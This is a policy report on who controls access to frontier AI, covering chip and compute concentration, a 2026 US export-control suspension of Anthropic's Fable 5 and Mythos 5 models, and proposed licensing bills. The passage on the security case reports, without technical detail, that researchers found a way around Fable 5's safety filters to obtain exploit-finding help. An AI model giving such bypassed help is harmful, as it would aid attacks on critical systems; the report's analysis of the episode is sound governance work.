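# Shared or Concentrated Control of AI Deployment: Institutional Designs for Wider Access

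## What sharing access to AI means, and who controls it now

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to use an AI model or the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs one. Control is the power to decide who gets that access, on what terms, and when it ends. Five American companies hold most of the control over the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The US government, which has legal authority over all five, holds much of the rest. Hardly any of OpenAI's roughly one billion users have a part in its decisions.

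Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed ways to widen access to AI, including licensing laws, public computing centres, jointly owned laboratories, treaties, broad share ownership and free publication of the models. Their backers usually describe the aim as "shared" AI, but the term covers several different things, and a design can achieve one without changing the others. This is because several things have to happen before a model answers a question, and someone can stop the process at each step.

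### From chips to applications

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the full supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Four broad layers cover most of what matters for access: chips, data centres, trained models, and the applications that companies build on those models.

**Chips.** The American company Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, but it does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. TSMC is a "pure-play foundry", a company that only makes chips designed by other companies. It took 75% of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73%, according to a Counterpoint estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3*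 (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, not just AI chips.

A chip designer with no slot on TSMC's production lines has no chips to sell, and a buyer with no allocation from Nvidia has to wait. Only a few buyers are at the front of the queue. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to a disclosure used for the estimates in *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips. Governments can also exclude buyers. The United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on supplying foreign countries or foreign nationals, to restrict the chips that China can buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

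**Data centres.** The answer to "who has the compute?" depends on whether one counts owners, locations or users.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. This count excludes chips smuggled into China, which may make up about a third of China's total, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

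Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% is located in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap is widening, as the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 was 78% (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). China has a larger share of the world's chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are weaker models. It had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres that companies were running or building in July 2026 (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). Germany, Japan and France, despite their wealth and long history in scientific computing, had only marginal roles in Epoch AI's May 2025 data on large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that companies' share of total performance rose rapidly while the share of governments and universities shrank.

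OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model makers, own very little of the hardware they depend on. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer uses in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using more.

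These fleets are large, but OpenAI's made up only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing which ads and posts people see. A government that wants compute for public use therefore doesn't have to take it from a frontier laboratory, but it does have to outbid another buyer.

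**Trained models.** Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A company can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and sell use of the model over the internet, which is called API access. With API access, the company can refuse a customer or a whole country, and can end the service later. It can also keep its best model for internal use only. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers this dangerous enough to suggest legally requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance.

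Applications such as coding assistants, customer-service bots and legal research tools mostly run on another company's model. Their makers can refuse customers, but every company above them in the supply chain can also refuse to serve the makers. This already happens in a mild form. Scientific American reported that developers in 2026 complained of usage limits and of model companies blocking third-party tools, and that some read both as signs of a compute shortage.

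### Four things people call sharing

A person or a country might have a share in AI in any of these senses:

- **Use of a model**, through a subscription, an API or a downloaded copy.
- **Resources to build a model**, chiefly chips, along with data and skilled staff.
- **Money from a model**, as dividends, tax revenue or payments out of a common fund.
- **A say in decisions** about a model, through votes, board seats or a veto.

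Writers on the subject often conflate different kinds of sharing. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven types. It separates joint research from the "distribution of benefits or access", a useful distinction because joint research gives members a part in building something, while distribution gives them only the output. But its distribution category includes both money and use of AI, and a country could easily receive one without the other.

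Vietnam shows that a country can have some of the four without the others. People there can open a ChatGPT account, so the country has use of a frontier model. It also has a place in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov find four positions on Vietnamese territory, including plants that assemble and test chips for other companies, but firms headquartered in Vietnam account for just one position. They stress that neither hosting a position nor being home to the firm that holds it gives a government control. No Vietnamese company has anything near the million or so H100-equivalents of a leading developer. Wages and taxes from the chip plants stay in Vietnam, but those are payment for work done, and the profit on the models belongs to shareholders elsewhere. Vietnam's government can regulate or block a foreign AI service inside its borders, but it has no power to make an American company offer one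 or keep offering it.

### Weights, API access and GPU hours as economic goods

What an institution can share, and how, depends partly on the kind of good. Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if someone can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it.

Street lighting is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good. A subscription television channel is excludable but not rival, so economists call it a club good. Fish in the open sea are rival and hard to fence off, so a fishery is a common-pool resource. A loaf of bread is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good.

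Published model weights are close to a pure public good. Downloading them leaves the original intact, and once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them. Unpublished weights are also non-rival, because they can be copied just as easily, but the owner excludes everyone else by keeping them secret. The owner therefore decides whether a model's weights become a public good.

API access is a club good because the company can switch off any account and, at quiet times, one more user doesn't affect the others. At busy times, users compete for capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company short of capacity has to ration access by price or usage limits, and the more it rations, the more access resembles a private good.

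GPU hours, meaning time on an AI chip, are private goods, because two jobs cannot both use a chip's full power in the same hour and its operator can lock anyone out. A public computing pool is therefore not strictly a "commons", though people sometimes call it one, but it can be overused in the same way as a shared fishery. If every eligible researcher can use the pool free of charge, each has a reason to ask for more time than the work requires, and the queue grows. The pool therefore needs rules about who can take how much. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that users of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often avoided ruin by writing and enforcing such rules themselves.

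The goods also depend on one another. Free model weights are of little use to someone who cannot get the GPU hours to run them, so where chips are scarce, publishing a large model gives people less access than it seems to.

### Why there are so few suppliers

A developer pays to create a model once, however many people use it. If a model costs $5 billion to create, that is $5 per user for a company with a billion users and $500 per user for one with ten million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either attracts more users. Serving users also costs money, which limits this advantage, but Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training.

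Computing power for AI has become very expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, reproducing OpenAI's fleet as it stood at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $87 billion. Renting spreads the bill over time, but it is still large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

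Money doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the supply of chips is limited. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates held, the largest training run's share of new capacity would double every year. That cannot continue indefinitely, but while it does, it favours companies that can order chips in bulk years ahead. The largest training runs are correspondingly concentrated in a few companies. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, led by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The ranking is incomplete, since about half of the notable models in the underlying database, including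 many of the newest, have no estimate.

Other forces push towards more suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, so a small firm with a capable open-weight model can soon afford to serve customers with it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, though they help the leaders too, which is one reason the frontier does not get cheaper to reach. The leaders are also close together. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable" and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other over the past couple of years. The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects model makers to end up as low-margin commodity suppliers. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a sudden surge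 in essentially one use, software development, and says a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way.

Cotra worries that the rival companies may not stay this close. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a three-month lead could become a very large lead in ability, and the leading company might stay ahead permanently. So whether rivals that are now a few months apart remain close depends on how fast automated research goes.

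*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) starts from this uncertainty and describes four possible markets, based on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application makers and distributors |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application makers |
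| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general purposes | Low | Firms with their own data and deep ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier laboratories and the largest technology companies |

Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the present valuations of the frontier laboratories. The essay is written for European policymakers, and its scenarios are reasoned possibilities, so they cannot establish which market will develop. They do show that today's concentration among model makers is a poor guide to future concentration. The evidence from 2026 looks most like Brent Crude AI, in which the few companies that can afford to build models offer similar products. Cotra's feedback loop would move the market towards Big AI.

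In all four, "compute and chip providers always win". This may be the essay's most useful point for anyone trying to spread access. In five years, it may turn out that schemes for sharing models were sharing something that was never scarce. Compute stays scarce whichever way the market goes, and a scheme that shares it will be buying from the same few suppliers.

### Four questions to ask of any design

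Arrangements for access to AI differ in who makes the decisions, who may use the system, who pays, and who can cut users off. The power to cut users off is separate from the power to make decisions because a body with no role in running a service may still be able to stop it.

An ordinary paid account with a frontier developer is the baseline for comparison. The company's management decides what to release and on what terms. Anyone can use the service if they live in a country the company serves, accept the conditions and can afford the price. Subscriptions fund the service, and investors cover any shortfall. The company can close the account, and its cloud suppliers could in principle stop the service for everyone. The US government can also stop it, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

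## The US government's control over who may use the strongest models

At the start of 2026, an American company did not need permission to release a frontier model. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back a new model because the US government wanted them to, although Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. The change began in April, when Anthropic restricted a model on its own initiative.

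### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who want to repair the flaws and those who want to exploit them. Anthropic's reason for holding it back was that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), published that day.

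Anthropic gave access through its Project Glasswing programme. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. The listed price was $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

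On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose them mainly by how much harm a successful attack on their code would do, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet the company's security requirements.

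This is a defensible way to ration a dangerous tool. Everyone who relies on a partner's software gains some protection, even if they never use the model. But only about 200 organisations could use it, and Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. The company consulted the US government and the security industry about the expansion, then made the choices itself.

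### The June 2 executive order

On the day of that expansion, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing in May but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the most prominent objection was that the draft would slow American developers in their race with China. A narrower concern was that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The May draft allowed officials up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

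*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a government review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

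Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

One provision of Trump's order could widen access by directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The review does not widen access in this way. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, and that press reports of a 30-day wait before *public* release are mistaken. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which the partner stage must end, so a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

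### Nineteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt, so most Americans could have kept their access under the rule. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for every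 customer. Its other models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model cut off for everyone, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only that way. This claim has some support, because an official told the news site Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which is a reason to keep it from everyone. But the remark does not prove that Lutnick foresaw the effect of a letter about foreigners.

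By June 15, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office was lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). A day later, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026) relayed a report that none of the other members of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, would get access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the answer to Britain was "zero chance".

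On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations, so a British engineer at an American company on the list could use the model even though the British government's request had been refused.

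| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with a wider return under discussion |

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

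In the meantime, Anthropic had added a filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for official testing.

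### Export law applied to a running model

Lutnick's June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The bureau usually controls exports through published rules, but it had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which the rules call a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to a foreign Anthropic employee in California.

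The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

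A harder problem for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government would likely respond that access could amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover the version that computers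 run. Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for software already in wide circulation.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favourable to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One theory in the essay was that a model's dangerous answers could themselves be controlled technology. But the essay appeared on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which targets the two models and does not mention particular answers. The later, more sceptical reading is therefore better supported by the evidence.

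Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later but did not give up the power it had asserted. Mayer Brown warned that the government's reasoning could also apply to any company selling AI-driven cloud products, especially security tools that attackers could also use.

### The security case

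The government had serious reasons for concern, including several in Anthropic's own description of the model. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public release, is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anyone who fully bypassed them would have had something close to Mythos 5.

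Amazon researchers then reported a way round the filters. Rozenshtein relays the account of Sacks, who described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and called the result a working cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials also feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence would use the model. In a government test, Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours, which gave officials reason to doubt their own defences.

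Timing also mattered because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this strong within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, a few weeks to repair government systems would be useful, and waiting would do much less harm than an attack on a power grid or a bank.

Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night the letter arrived. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that experts already knew about. On June 30 it conceded that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But by then Anthropic had repeated the exercise with older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get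 elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable was withdrawn.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. Its statements also do not address Sacks's claim that it had refused an earlier request. However, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cyber weapon was on open sale. The evidence supports a short pause while someone independent checked the report, but it gives much less support to cutting off one company's product worldwide when rival models could do the same things.

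### Why "voluntary" review worked like permission

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The company had planned to open the model to everyone but limited access at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

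No law had obliged OpenAI to wait. The June 2 order made review voluntary, and clause 3(c) disclaimed licensing. But that clause limits only how officials may read its own section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on export law, so it could remove a model from the market without formally contradicting the order. Any developer that received a government request after June 12 knew that refusing could lead to its model's removal.

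Think tanks with very different politics concluded that the review is mandatory in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review voluntary "in name only". The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto preapproval regime and says its author predicted one when Trump signed the order.

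It is harder to show that OpenAI acted out of fear. The company called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process for future releases, and one of its executives had told Politico, a news outlet, that the company would lobby for mandatory evaluations of advanced models. OpenAI may have seen some advantage in cooperating. Still, the preview worked like a licence, in that it ended when the government agreed that it could.

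### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the permanent review framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the large developers had read the rules, while open-source developers, who publish their models or code, were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right demanded that the rules be published. The secrecy directly limits access, because a small company cannot design a model or plan a launch around a threshold it has never seen. There is a fair argument for keeping the cyber tests themselves classified, since a published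 test would help developers train models to pass it and might show attackers what officials worry about. That argument does not apply to the review procedure, including how long a review lasts, who qualifies as a trusted partner, and how a company can contest a result.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. In early November, officials declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

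### Arbitrariness, favouritism and the missing appeal

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the June system to Politico as "opaque, almost vibes-based", in remarks that PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and so not hiring the experts that such reviews need. Anthropic objected to the standard for recalling a model. It argued that if one narrow way around a safeguard justifies a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every such attempt.

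The suspicion of favouritism began with the Defense Department's earlier dispute with Anthropic. The two had been in conflict for months over how the military could use Anthropic's models, and the department was fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to impose the controls on other models with comparable abilities.

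Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request, which counts against the idea that officials were simply punishing an enemy. But OpenAI had clearance in 12 days, whereas Anthropic lost a product already on sale to a legal order that came without warning. The Center for American Progress allows that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more that, under secret rules, a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

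Just Security adds that officials can favour some companies without being hostile to others. The order has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Large developers may be content with a discretionary system because they have the contacts to influence it and smaller rivals do not. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contained no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach agencies early.

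A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has few ways to challenge them. The NSA's test is classified, and the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. An "is informed" letter takes effect before any hearing, and a company that "voluntarily" accepts a request has no formal decision to challenge. Customers have even less recourse because they had no part in the company's dealings with officials. Legion LegalTech sued to try to overcome this.

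Anthropic supports the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to require fair and transparent procedures. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to write one.

### What allied governments got

Before June 12, several US allies had some access. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had obtained it from Anthropic earlier that month. Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. All of this depended on whether Anthropic would offer access and the US government would allow it.

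When Fable 5 returned on July 1, British, Canadian and European customers regained access because the controls had ended for everyone, not because their governments had won an exemption. The June 26 approval of Mythos 5 covered only US organisations, and Anthropic was still talking to American officials about restoring access for its international partners.

European governments kept pressing for access. Before NATO's meeting in Ankara on July 7 and 8, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European Union institutions had openly demanded Mythos for cyber defence. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced, and that allies could have any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The subject was barely on the official agenda. European allies were also building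 their own defence AI, and the EU is paying for shared computing centres, but neither effort provided a substitute for Mythos that summer.

In September, Anthropic itself declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Britain could not compel Anthropic to provide access, just as it could not compel Trump to grant an exemption.

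### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid the question of who gets access by releasing nothing. Using a dangerous model only internally keeps it away from criminals and hostile states, but it also means that only the company's staff benefit from it. If the model speeds up AI research, the company's lead grows out of outsiders' sight. The US review does little about this. Its 30-day period is counted back from the date a developer plans to share a model with partners, so it never starts for a developer with no such plan, although that developer can still volunteer the model for assessment. Export controls can apply inside a company, as they did to Anthropic's foreign employees, but they can only take access away. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell outsiders access to any model they use internally would fill the gap, but the June order contains no similar requirement.

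### The position in December 2026

The US government's control now rests on the June order, an unpublished framework and a disputed reading of export law. It has not stopped new releases. In November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, successors to the two models it had withdrawn. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot know what standard officials apply to such launches.

Companies still decide what to build and whether to offer it to anyone. For the models with the strongest cyber capabilities, the order provides a role for the government in choosing the first users, and officials showed in June that they can delay access for everyone else. Customers and investors pay, except where use is free, as with Anthropic's credits for Glasswing partners. A company can end access to its own models, and the Commerce Department can end access by sending one company a letter that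 takes effect the same evening. Users, smaller developers and allied governments can lobby or sue, but they have no vote in these decisions.

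## How a licensing law could widen or narrow access

In June 2026, American AI companies faced something close to licensing, though no statute established it. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. A licensing law would put the requirements in writing. It could widen access by limiting how long officials may hold a model back and by making companies serve customers they would rather turn away. It could also narrow access by adding a cost that only the largest companies can bear.

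### The steps of a licence

The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft's design before a manufacturer may produce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine what American law would require of a similar scheme for AI, in which a developer would need permission before training a model, publishing its weights or offering API access.

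A statute of this kind would have to settle six things, roughly in the order a developer would meet them:

1. **Coverage.** Congress names an agency and defines which models need a licence, for instance by the compute used in training.
2. **Tests.** The developer submits a safety case, which is an argument backed by test results that the model is safe enough to release. The agency or an approved laboratory checks it.
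3. **Decision.** The agency answers by a fixed date. The statute should also settle whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal.
4. **Reasons.** The agency explains its decision and publishes the explanation, minus anything dangerous.
5. **Appeal.** A developer that loses can get a hearing and then go to court.
6. **Expiry.** The licence runs out unless the agency renews it.

Several of these steps come from free-speech law. If courts treat a model as a form of speech, a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway. They suggest expiry dates for a different reason: a permanent licence would be harder for officials to withdraw because it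 would give the developer a permanent legal claim. Expiry dates would be convenient for the agency but less convenient for a hospital that has built its software on a licensed model.

Congress would have to pass the law itself. Under the "major questions doctrine", which the Supreme Court applied against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has that authority over AI models in general.

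Mark and Scher worry most about speed. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 in final review, or 210 to 240 days in total, not counting the time it takes to write. The steps they list for approving a new reporting form add up to 268 days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was on its second successor by November, so a rule begun in April would have arrived about two models late. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. The public would then lose its chance to take part, because the comment period is the only stage at which anyone can put an objection on the record and expect officials to answer it.

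### The bills before Congress

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, address who may stop a frontier model, but neither requires a licence to release one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed Obernolte's bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

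| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Built with compute worth more than $100 million |
| Companies covered | Any that trains such a model, with heavier duties for larger ones | Those that offer outsiders access and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
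| On what ground | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | None required, but a report goes to Congress |

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer. All developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. "Large" developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly outside audit. "Very large" developers must hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The bill defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has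 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. Otherwise, the developer can release the model without anyone's approval.

The Secretary's emergency power is the part of the bill closest to what happened in June. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and Congress gets a copy within three days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then hand over the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supports it, and rule within 30 days. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

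This is much better than a letter with no details, but it has gaps. No court may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this timetable they could have ended before a judge reviewed them. The Secretary has to publish only final orders, so the public might never read the reasons for a ban that ends before one is issued. Customers cannot request the hearing or apply to have an order lifted.

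The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as the model's use by a foreign intelligence service, could argue that the procedure was not required.

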